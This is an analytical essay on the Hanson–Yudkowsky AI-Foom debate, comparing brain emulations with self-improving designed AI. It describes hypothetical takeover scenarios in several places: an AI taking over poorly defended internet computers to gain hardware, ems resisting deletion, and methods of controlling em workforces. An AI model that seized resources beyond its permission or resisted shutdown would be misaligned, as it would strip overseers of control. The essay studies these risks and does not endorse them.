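# Emulations versus De Novo AI in the Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate

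## The 2008 debate and its two routes to machine intelligence

The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom debate was a public argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how machine intelligence would arrive and who would hold the resulting power. Most of it took place in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. "Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid rise from modest to overwhelming ability, also called a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of the rest of the world in this way. Hanson also expected very fast growth by historical standards, but he thought many competitors and trading partners would share it.

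In the 2008 debate, Hanson reasoned mostly from whole brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains that people would copy and hire out in a competitive economy. Yudkowsky reasoned from de novo AI, a machine intelligence with its own design, which it would then improve.

### The debaters and the record

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to a biographical note in Reason, and he often cited that experience in the debate when he called AI hard. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of giving a very powerful AI goals that are good for people. Carl Shulman, a researcher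 on AI risk, contributed two guest posts, and the economist James Miller contributed one. All three posts were about emulations, which both guests considered a less peaceful prospect than Hanson did.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued in June 2008. Hanson opened the main debate on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success. He set out the points of agreement and disagreement on 18 November, published his em scenario on 22 November, and began to wrap up on 7 December. Some of the sharpest exchanges are in the comments under the posts.

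They met again on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against, so Hanson gained the majority despite losing seven votes. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and Hanson thought it revealed little about him because contrarians usually "win" such debates. A reader in the online discussion *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out that the margin had moved by less than the number of people who stopped voting. The numbers support little beyond the moderator's report that many more listeners were undecided than before.

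The standard record of the debate is a free book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013). It collects the posts, selected comments, a transcript of the Jane Street event, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a later technical report by Yudkowsky.

### What an em is, and what it does without

Hanson first called the copied minds in his scenario "bots". In the comments he suggested "ems" instead, and Yudkowsky accepted the word but asked what had been wrong with "uploads". Fourteen years before the debate, Hanson (1994) had asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to make human-level AI.

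The most detailed technical account the debaters had was *Whole Brain Emulation* by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), which grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson attended. They describe the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Hanson later described it more briefly to the science writer Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, as porting the software in a specific human brain to new computer hardware.

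Emulating a brain takes three steps. First, technicians would have to preserve the brain chemically, cut it into manageable pieces and image all of it finely enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which are around 50 nanometres across. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Second, software would have to build a model of the brain's cells by cleaning up the images, tracing each cell, finding its connections, identifying its type, and estimating the numbers that govern how it responds to signals. Third, a computer with enough memory and speed would have to run the model, along with a simulated body for it to control.

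None of these steps requires a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. If the brain ties concepts together with synchronised oscillations, for example, a correct model of the neurons will oscillate in the right way even if nobody on the project knows the theory.

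Emulation still requires some understanding. The builders must know which details matter and be able to test whether the emulation works. The approach also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the existence of a level of detail between atoms and the whole brain below which a simple summary can replace the finer workings. Most workshop participants guessed that this level lay between networks of spiking neurons and chemical concentrations inside cells. If there is no such level, emulation is infeasible. A lower level generally requires less insight but far more data and computing power, so an emulation project can, up to a point, use more hardware to make up for limited understanding.

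In 2008, de novo AI seemed to require an understanding of intelligence that emulation did not. The debaters usually called it "hand-coded" AI, and they pictured programmers writing a mind much as other programmers write an operating system. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) draws the same contrast between emulation and AI of novel design, and suggests that emulation may need less of an intellectual breakthrough. Yudkowsky thought the field lacked the theory it needed. In his post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he listed five popular proposals for building AI without understanding it, including copying the brain part by part and running neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain. He granted that copying the brain would eventually work, given enough time and resources, but complained that people proposed it to avoid solving the problem.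 Hanson replied that some systems may just be a mass of details that have to be mastered as details. He too expected hand-coding to need insights, "a few big and lots of little" ones, but he did not count on a compact theory to supply them.

### What they agreed on, and the odds

Hanson's post of 18 November, "Setting the Stage", lists seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree:

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserves thought now.
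2. Hand-coding and the emulation of real human brains are both feasible approaches.
3. Machine intelligence will more likely than not appear within a century, although progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
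6. Long-term historical trends are suggestive about the future, but not strongly so.
7. Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

This is a good deal of common ground. Neither man doubted that the machines would come, and neither thought the danger imaginary.

Two disagreements remained. Hanson thought emulation was more likely to succeed first, while Yudkowsky thought direct coding was, a difference Hanson called modest. The larger disagreement was over how likely a single hand-coded system was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

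Both figures are Hanson's. In the comment that the book reprints under the post, Yudkowsky neither confirmed nor corrected the 10%. He objected only that he was getting too much credit, since the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the intelligence explosion long before. Hanson gave no date for the figures and did not say whether he was assuming that hand-coded AI would arrive before ems. They are best read as a rough measure of how far apart the two men felt they were. At Jane Street, Hanson told the audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on the possibility, but he worried that such an exciting scenario would draw attention away from more likely ones.

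Hanson attributed the gap to a difference in method. He relied on concepts that economists had tested over decades on innovation and growth, and he complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that few other analysts had adopted. Hanson had presented his approach to a general audience that June in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

### Emulation as an anchor for dates

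Hanson thought emulation would probably come before hand-coded AI. He wrote that "reasonable trend projections" suggested emulation would take about two to six decades, which from 2008 means roughly 2028 to 2068. He had no trend to extend for hand-coded AI, so he took at face value both the apparent progress and the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades off. The margin is not wide, since "many decades" and "two to six decades" overlap.

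Emulation appeals to forecasters because they can estimate what it requires. Sandberg and Bostrom describe choosing a level of detail, calculating the scanning resolution, storage and computing power it demands, and extending trends in microscopy and computing until they meet those demands at a given price. They noted that AI had no clear metric of how far away success was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still credits emulation with more measurable milestones than AI's capability benchmarks provide. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated the timing under many combinations of assumptions and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible.

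Hanson used the arrival date of emulations as a reference point for his other forecasts. He argued in 2007 that if one can roughly estimate that date, then judging AI to be easier or harder than emulation also gives an estimate for AI.

Yudkowsky had once made similar forecasts, based on when computers would match the brain's processing power. In his post "The Weak Inside View" he explained that he had stopped because the brain's hardware needs are a poor guide to a machine's unless the machine reproduces the brain's algorithms exactly. This is a strong objection to dating de novo AI from computer speeds, but it doesn't undermine Hanson's em forecast, because an em does reproduce those algorithms. The weakness in Hanson's forecast is cell modelling, which depends on biological understanding and so doesn't improve along a trend that can be plotted, as scanners and computers do. Hanson said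 in 2011 that it was harder to predict when the modelling would be finished than when the scanning would be. His method therefore gives the earliest date at which the equipment would be good enough.

Yudkowsky had a more basic doubt about whether emulation would come first, which he had raised on a mailing list on 10 November 2007. He asked whether anyone in the history of technology had first duplicated a desirable effect by copying biology at a lower level of organisation, without understanding how the effect came about. Cars and sonar do not emulate the biochemistry of horses and bats, and engineers did not invent suspension bridges by simulating spiders. He argued that in each case people understood the principle first and then designed backwards from the result they wanted, so the phenomenon was no longer mysterious by the time anyone could duplicate it. He expected the same to be true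 of intelligence.

Hanson (2007) answered the next day in *What best evidence for fast AI?* He knew of no important biological case and agreed that this "should give us pause". But he wrote that people often copy complicated non-biological things without understanding them when they care about the relation between input and output. They record music and port old software to new computers, and firms copy other firms' procedures without knowing why they work. Nobody wants a car to respond to the world as a horse would, but a brain's responses are the reason to copy it. He doubted that anyone had ever before really wanted to reproduce the input and output of complex biological software.

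This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky's examples of horses and bats, but the comparison with porting software depends on a large assumption about the brain. An emulator for an old computer works because the computer's bits and operations can be described separately from its electronics, so the programmer can ignore the voltages. Whether the brain has a similar level of description is an open question, known as scale separation. Yudkowsky's examples show that technologies rarely begin by copying something without understanding it, but they don't establish that this approach would fail for the brain, since what is being copied is itself a kind of information processing.

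### Why the choice of route mattered

An em would have a human personality, memories and motives. Yudkowsky put ems in the "modified-human family" rather than among AIs, and he expected them to have the usual human troubles, including resentment of exploitation. Hanson thought this made the future open to social science, because if the new minds are people, what economists know about wages, property and trade still applies to them. A de novo AI inherits none of these human traits and has whatever goals its design gives it, which is why Yudkowsky thought designing those goals was so urgent.

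The order of arrival also matters to the larger disagreement, because anyone who expects ems first has some reason to think a hand-coded foom less likely. In his post "Wrapping Up", Hanson argued that a sudden takeover by an AI was less of a concern in a world that already had ems. The AI would have less of a hardware advantage over them, and its builders could match its values to human ones more reliably by modeling it on em minds.

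The route also affects how far one project could get ahead. Emulation needs microscopes, image software, cell models and a great deal of computing, and Hanson could not imagine enough different ways of combining them for the leader to be much more than a year ahead. With de novo AI, the possible lead depends on how much of the difficulty lies in a few ideas. Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that the field needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality, few enough that one small team might conceivably find them and keep them to itself. Hanson thought that a mind's power came mostly from its content, meaning its many small pieces of knowledge and skill, and that no small team could accumulate enough of it alone.

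Shulman doubted that emulation was such a safe route, even under Hanson's own assumptions. He pointed out that the first project with cheap ems could run millions of copies of its best engineers and use them to make better ems.

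## Hanson's case: emulations in a competitive economy

Hanson's forecast began with economic history. He expected growth to speed up greatly because it had done so before, and he thought ems were the most likely cause.

### Growth modes

Hanson saw the human past as a few long periods of steady doubling, which he called growth modes, separated by abrupt speed-ups. In IEEE Spectrum, he measured the oldest mode, hunting and gathering, by population. Over roughly 2 million years, some 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million people, doubling every quarter of a million years. For the industrial period and much of the farming period, he used economists' estimates of world output.

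| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 200 years ago | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added an earlier transition, the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, but he admitted that the record grows more speculative further back in time.

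If the next speed-up resembled the last two, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to month. The article's own figures give a somewhat slower result, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, but even an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Hanson also expected the change to come quickly. Even if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and within two more years it might grow a million-fold.

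Hanson acknowledged that two or three speed-ups are very little data. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between one quarter and one half.

Growth rates alone don't show who would benefit, so Hanson argued separately for a distributed takeoff. He noted on Overcoming Bias that early adopters seemed to have gained less from each successive transition. Protohumans could not pass their better brains to chimpanzees, so the innovation spread only as humans displaced other animals, whereas people could copy farming and industry from their neighbours. Trade also helped spread the gains. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, which was closely tied to it, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders. Hanson added that the economy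 now doubles in fewer generations, so the first movers' descendants have less time to multiply. He conceded that this reason was sensitive to generation times, and ems would weaken it badly because they can be copied as adults, without the twenty years a human takes to grow up.

### Tools that improve tools

The closest real case to his imaginary UberTool that Hanson knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team improve those same tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

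Hanson thought that a useful tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as key ideas, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, and he did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea. Yudkowsky answered that the mouse did too little to make people better at inventing. He guessed that computers made people perhaps 10% better at the thinking that leads to better computers, and said that things would have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson found 10% implausibly low as the difference between an office worker of the 1950s and someone with modern tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the improvement that people could reinvest in further improvement.

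The Engelbart case is good evidence that a head start in understanding is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about ems, because an em can do the inventing itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about what widens or narrows a lead. Hanson's post "Friendliness Factors", which he and Yudkowsky reprint, lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks and when firms share standards or buy inputs from each other. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and suggested several more. He gave particular attention to how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement.

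### From the first em to an em economy

Hanson applied this thinking to ems in "Emulations Go Foom". He assumed that no other form of machine intelligence had arrived and examined the financial incentives.

An em that cost less to run than most human workers earn would be worth many trillions of dollars to whoever had exclusive rights to it, so a project with a 1% chance of success might in theory be worth a trillion dollars to society. No investor would pay that much, partly because a successful project would keep only a fraction of the gain and partly because too many credible-seeming people make wild claims. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from those failures what to avoid.

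Eventually one project would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, with its closest rivals perhaps a year behind. The news would draw enormous investment into the race. The leader would then focus on making its em cheaper by simplifying the emulation and checking that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily, but further savings to quickly become hard to find. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding the mind being simplified. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed.

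Sales would begin when an em's cost, adjusted for its speed, fell substantially below the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. Selling ems would risk leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product, which would give rivals time. The first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell ems, and the first seller might not be the first to make them very cheap. The winner might earn trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But Hanson did not see how anyone could take over the world unless there were a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

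The whole economy would then speed up, in a kind of shared foom, even if ems were no cleverer than people. Hanson noted in IEEE Spectrum that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheap labour affects nearly everything, while even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital. Making workers as needed, instead of raising and educating them, could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would also fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a larger computer industry would make computers improve even faster.

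### Why humans would keep their property

Most humans could not live on their labour in this economy, because owners could copy ems until em wages fell to the cost of running one, far below what a human body needs. They would have to live on what they owned. Land and shares in the businesses that supply ems would gain value about as fast as the economy grew, so Hanson thought that even a small part of this wealth would support people comfortably. The argument does not cover people without assets, who would depend on the generosity of others.

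Hanson argued that trillions of faster minds would leave that property alone because they would use the same institutions. Short people do not conspire to murder tall people, he wrote, because the two groups trade with each other and intermarry, whereas wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups. He concluded that ems well integrated into the human economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone, and that self-interest would restrain the powerful as it always had.

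Shulman thought self-interest would have the opposite effect. Rulers spare outsiders partly because they can trade with them or tax them, and both reasons weaken once a human's labour is worth less than his food. He added that most genocides of the past century had involved murdering a disproportionately prosperous minority and seizing its property. Hanson called this reasoning paranoid and observed that war was rare and becoming rarer. That record comes from a world where nearly everyone's work was worth something to somebody, so it is limited reassurance if human work loses its value.

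### Shulman's model of an em explosion

Shulman's main objection, in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", starts when Hanson's leading project is ready to sell. Its ems now cost less to run than they can earn in wages, so running another copy of one of its own engineers is cheaper than hiring a person. Computing hardware, rather than the supply of experts, now limits its research. A few thousand people of mixed ability had brought the project this far, but with a large share of a nation's server farms it could run many millions of copies of the best of them.

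He described the process with three quantities:

- s is the stock of knowledge, in researcher-years spent on improving the em design.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has.
- e is efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

At any moment h·e researchers are at work, so the stock of knowledge s grows at the rate ds/dt = h·e(s). Shulman held h fixed in the short run. The outcome depends on how much efficiency e rises as s grows, and he did not specify that function.

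A worked example shows how much it matters. Let s0 be the starting stock and u = s/s0, and choose units so that e = 1 when u = 1. The equation becomes du/dt = (h/s0)·e(u). If h/s0 is 1 per year, the ems, working at their initial pace, would add as much knowledge in a year as the project had already accumulated. The table gives the results for three possible functions e, each with the original hardware and with ten times as much.

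| Efficiency | h/s0 = 1 per year | h/s0 = 10 per year |
|---|---|---|
| e = √u | u reaches 2.25 after one year | u reaches 36 after one year |
| e = u | u grows 2.72-fold each year, doubling every 8.3 months | u grows about 22,000-fold each year, doubling every 25 days |
| e = u² | u diverges after one year | u diverges after about five weeks |

With e = √u, each doubling takes longer than the last. On the smaller hardware base, the first takes about ten months and the second about fourteen. With e = u², the stock becomes infinite at a finite date, so in practice the project would run into some limit that the equation omits.

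Steady doubling requires efficiency (e) to rise in proportion to knowledge (u), so Shulman was right that it needs a very specific function. Shulman also wrote that each value of h, the amount of hardware, needs a different function, but that is true only if the doubling time has to stay the same. The function e = u gives steady doubling at any h, and more hardware just shortens the doubling time.

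Ten times the hardware moves a project along the same curve ten times as fast, whatever the function. Shulman also argued that diminishing returns might cancel out each improvement on a small hardware base, while a large base would set off an explosion. This equation does not support that without a further assumption. Speed still matters a great deal against a rival who is a year behind. Even with e = √u, the project with the larger hardware base would, after a year, be running six times as many researchers on each machine as when it started.

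Hanson's own guess about costs implies a different curve, steep at first and then nearly flat. The leader would make the easy savings quickly and then slow down while the others caught up, so its advantage would be large but brief unless it did something decisive in the meantime. The model also favors the leader by counting every researcher-year alike, even though a million copies working at once could duplicate effort or have to wait for experiments. Neither man had data that could determine the shape of e(s).

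Hanson said that Shulman's argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a firm using an em for its own research gives up the rent someone else would have paid for it (an opportunity cost), so producing ems cheaply brings wealth but no special advantage in research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its ems at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself were so much cheaper, firms would merge into giant cooperatives, whereas real conglomerates tend to be less efficient than separate firms. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

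The opportunity-cost argument holds once there is a market in ems. Before that, rivals cannot rent cheap ems, and they can spend borrowed money only on human researchers and inferior ems. Shulman thought a leader would prolong this period even if it cared only about profit, because selling the technology risked ending its monopoly. Meanwhile, the leader could raise money by selling music, books and games made by its ems, without revealing who had made them. The disagreement is therefore about how long a leader would wait before selling the technology, and whether its secrets would last that long.

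### Loyal copies and leaks

Shulman thought the secrets could last because the staff might all be copies of a few chosen people. A government could scan only able and loyal engineers, test copies of them exhaustively, and restore the workers from saved versions whenever their values began to drift. That would give it a cartel of millions of workers with the same aims, which no human organisation has ever had. It could use them to improve its ems, run its military robots and extend its control over the planet.

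Hanson expected profit-seeking firms to choose people to emulate for their sanity and earning power, and he thought such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running an em project, but wrote "let's agree to avoid the return of that prospect". Shulman later asked what probability he gave to a secret government project with a six-month lead. Hanson didn't give one, and asked for a fuller account of how a world dictatorship would arise.

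Hanson argued that human projects leak much more to each other than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. This is true but proves little, because Shulman's argument required secrecy only for months. Shulman noted that companies and armies often keep secrets that long, and that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from the Nazis better than from the Soviets, whose sympathisers had penetrated it. A commenter on Overcoming Bias added that a software firm can keep its program on its own server and sell only the results. Hanson still saw no reason why ems would be more winner-take-all than any other technology that undercuts competitors on cost.

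### The eviction dilemma

A day after presenting his model, Shulman considered what would happen inside a successful em economy. Suppose one of Google's server farms runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new one, work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and expect Google to evict them, which for an em can mean death. Most other ems can expect the same eventually, so the Alices would easily find allies.

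Hanson's peaceful, competitive economy is at risk whether or not the ems resist deletion. If they resist, the owners of capital, including biological humans, lose their property. If the owners can instead make whole lineages accept deletion, a government could use the same means of control to build an obedient em population and take over the world.

Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that people with ordinary personalities had put up with mass slavery and the killing of the unproductive elderly in poor societies, few of which were totalitarian. He suggested six ways to avoid revolts without slavery:

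1. Build devices into em bodies that can track and disable them.
2. Bring in better versions slowly, so that rebels find it harder to act at the same time.
3. Keep copies that will become obsolete together on hardware in different places.
4. Train each group of copies in several skills, so that one change in demand does not finish the group.
5. Use ems with no history of revolt, even in simulated tests.
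6. Let other copies of the same mind own the bodies and do the evicting.

Owners might also have to promise retirement, perhaps in a cheap, slow virtual world. Spreading out the copies and training them differently is a fair answer to half of the dilemma, since it keeps ems from organising without making them loyal to anybody. The tracking devices and simulated revolts are harder to defend, because a government that wanted an obedient workforce would start with them.

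### Miller's arms race

In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller argued that governments would intervene long before ems were cheap. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak computing instead of buying a machine, which might get it about $3 billion worth of hardware for the thousand hours it needed. Its em might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. The em would be useless as a worker, but everyone would know that costs would fall.

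Miller expected governments to respond by spending trillions. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and make ems safe, but they would face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better by taking risks whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to race, but doubted that it would be.

Hanson answered in "Total Tech Wars" that people can frame any large technology as a war, and that a total war exists once any substantial group believes it does. Talk of an inevitable race could therefore help to cause one. He also thought governments overrated the benefits of being first, and pointed to the many wasteful projects they had started to win technological races. This is sensible advice on how to talk about ems, but it does less to show that governments would stay calm, especially since he agreed that a state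 with good reason to think its rivals were at war might have to behave the same way.

Hanson makes his largest concession in the same post. If scanning and cell modelling were ready well before computers were cheap enough, ems would displace human workers gradually as computing costs fell. But if computers were already cheap when one group suddenly made the last modelling breakthrough, that group "could gain enormous wealth, to use as they saw fit". In Shulman's terms, h would be very large on the day the first em worked. Hanson had no strong reason to expect the gradual transition, because progress in cell modelling is so hard to predict.

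### *The Age of Em*

Hanson developed the scenario at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), which covers the work, cities and family life of ems. It keeps the main features of his 2008 account, including mass copying, subsistence wages and an economy that doubles every month. In the book, humans become retirees living on their investments. Ems leave them alone because both groups rely on the same legal and financial systems and have many social ties to each other. According to the Slate Star Codex review, Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% allowing for the chance that they would not.

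The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, objected that this peace would have to last for a very long time as the ems experience it, since fast ems live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each em generation had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in each human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations a year. The result depends heavily on his illustrative figure, since at 0.01% per generation the yearly risk is about 1%. But the objection holds at any figure above zero, because Hanson's comparison with today's retirees concerns a few human decades, and his humans would need institutions that last, in em time, far longer than any in history.

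Caplan himself did not expect the revolt, because he thought employers would copy the most docile people they could find. Hanson had allowed for this in 2008, writing that the em world might consist of trillions of copies of a few very docile minds. Such ems would not endanger their owners, but they would be the obedient workforce that Shulman feared a single project could use to take control.

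## Yudkowsky's case: a designed AI that improves itself

Hanson's growth figures come from a period when farmers and engineers added knowledge, tools and people but thought with much the same brains as their ancestors. Yudkowsky expected an AI to break this pattern because it could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He called this recursive self-improvement. He did not count the invention of science as an example, because it gave people better methods but left their neural circuitry unchanged.

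### Growth that feeds back into the improver

Yudkowsky used bonds to explain how feeding output back in as input turns linear growth into exponential growth. If an investor spends the interest, it stays the same every year, and total earnings follow y = mt. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, earnings follow dy/dt = my, whose solution is y = e^(mt).

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky applied this to the history of intelligence. Under roughly constant selection pressure, hominid brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Those brains then stayed about the same while human knowledge grew exponentially or faster. If an AI used its results to redesign its own mind, whatever was doing the improving would no longer stay constant. Yudkowsky thought the AI's growth would then either peter out, as improvements stopped leading to more improvements, or run away. Growth at a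 pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky gave examples of programs whose self-improvement soon stopped. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code and gain perhaps 50% in speed, but only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement before it stalled. He expected any new AI to stall in the same way if left alone, so programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were big enough to lead to others.

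A commenter objected that m can take any value in dy/dt = my, so no line separates fast growth from slow. This is true of the equation, but Yudkowsky's claim was about timescales, and he did not think such equations could describe a real AI anyway. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He saw no reason why the number of operations needed for a foom should fall within that range, so he expected a foom to take less than a week or more than a century. But this treats every tenfold range as about equally likely, and it counts only what happens inside the computer. Another commenter pointed out that people would do the early work on the AI and continue to build parts for it, which would limit the beginning of the process to human speeds.

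In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson responded by imagining a firm that surveys many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much faster or much slower than the interest rate. The firm asks for a million dollars because it would earn billions under the fast models. Hanson wrote that investors should refuse, since very few such investments have ever paid billions, however many models allow it. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would never take off, but noted that Microsoft and Google had taken off. Their success shows that explosive growth is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it from a particular AI.

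### What could set it off

Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, whose outcome depends on k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. At k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in roughly 1,150 generations, which he said could take a tenth of a second, while at k = 0.9994 it halves in about as many generations. Adding uranium to a pile can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing, because each neutron has more material to pass through, even though every fission works as before.

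More hardware could do the same for an AI. Yudkowsky imagined one that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents more computing power in the cloud. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and each later improvement to its code would take effect on all the new machines. He did not think more hardware would make up for a bad design. He said he would not fear Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts entered by hand, on a computer the size of the Moon.

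Processor speed was another untapped resource. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran two billion cycles a second. Nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking, so whoever found the right algorithm might immediately have a very fast AI.

Yudkowsky expected the largest jump when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, and so improve the ideas behind its design as well as its code. He thought the real foom would begin then, though a more primitive cascade might bring the AI to that point.

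Yudkowsky's argument assumes that better minds do not quickly become much harder to find. His evidence was that a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and did not take a thousand times as much evolutionary effort to produce. Hanson thought the factor of four was "far from sufficient" to rule out diminishing returns. He was right to doubt this evidence, since brain volume doesn't measure how hard a design was to find. Yudkowsky himself said that the human–chimpanzee gap only lightly suggested a sudden threshold, because several million years allowed time for many complex changes.

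### How fast it had to be

In Hanson's summary of the claim, an AI grows from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week. He put this growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky said this was wrong unless it referred to the very end of the process. He expected it to take some years of work to reach the critical point. The AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology (molecular-scale manufacturing), and grow further after that.

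In "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Allowing for a slower foom makes his case easier to believe, but at that speed the project also depends on people keeping it secret, as Shulman's em project did.

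### Why the gains would stay in one system

Rapid improvement could still benefit a whole industry. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky begins his argument for expecting a local takeoff with the state of AI software in 2008. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but nobody sold learned content that a program of another design could plug in.

Yudkowsky gave the example of two AIs seeing an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages even if they run identical code. They could start a common vocabulary from the apple they both saw, but somebody would have to design the language. Translation becomes far harder if the AIs also have different architectures. If computing is cheap, it is then easier for each AI to relearn everything from the raw data than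 to translate the other's thoughts.

Code changes have the same difficulty. An AI can install an improvement in its own code directly, but another AI with different code would need a different improvement. Yudkowsky accepted that general algorithms would be easier to transfer and that the best might be worth selling. But an AI buying one would need to understand what it was for and how to integrate it, and an AI that could do this could already do AI theory. By then, he thought, a takeoff should already have started in one system, with the gains compounding inside it.

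The argument covers trade between AIs, but people can also carry ideas from one system to another. An engineer can read a rival's paper or move to another firm, then rebuild the idea in a different design. That takes months, so for Yudkowsky's local takeoff to happen, the AI has to improve faster than engineers can copy its improvements.

In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that nearly every technology begins in many forms and then settles on a few. His examples of forms that lost included steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail. He said academic visionaries have little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers try much harder to follow standards and share sources. He thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can share improvements. Yudkowsky had described the AI field of 2008 fairly, but it had hardly any commercial products of the kind they were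 discussing. Hanson had the better precedents for what happens once there is a market.

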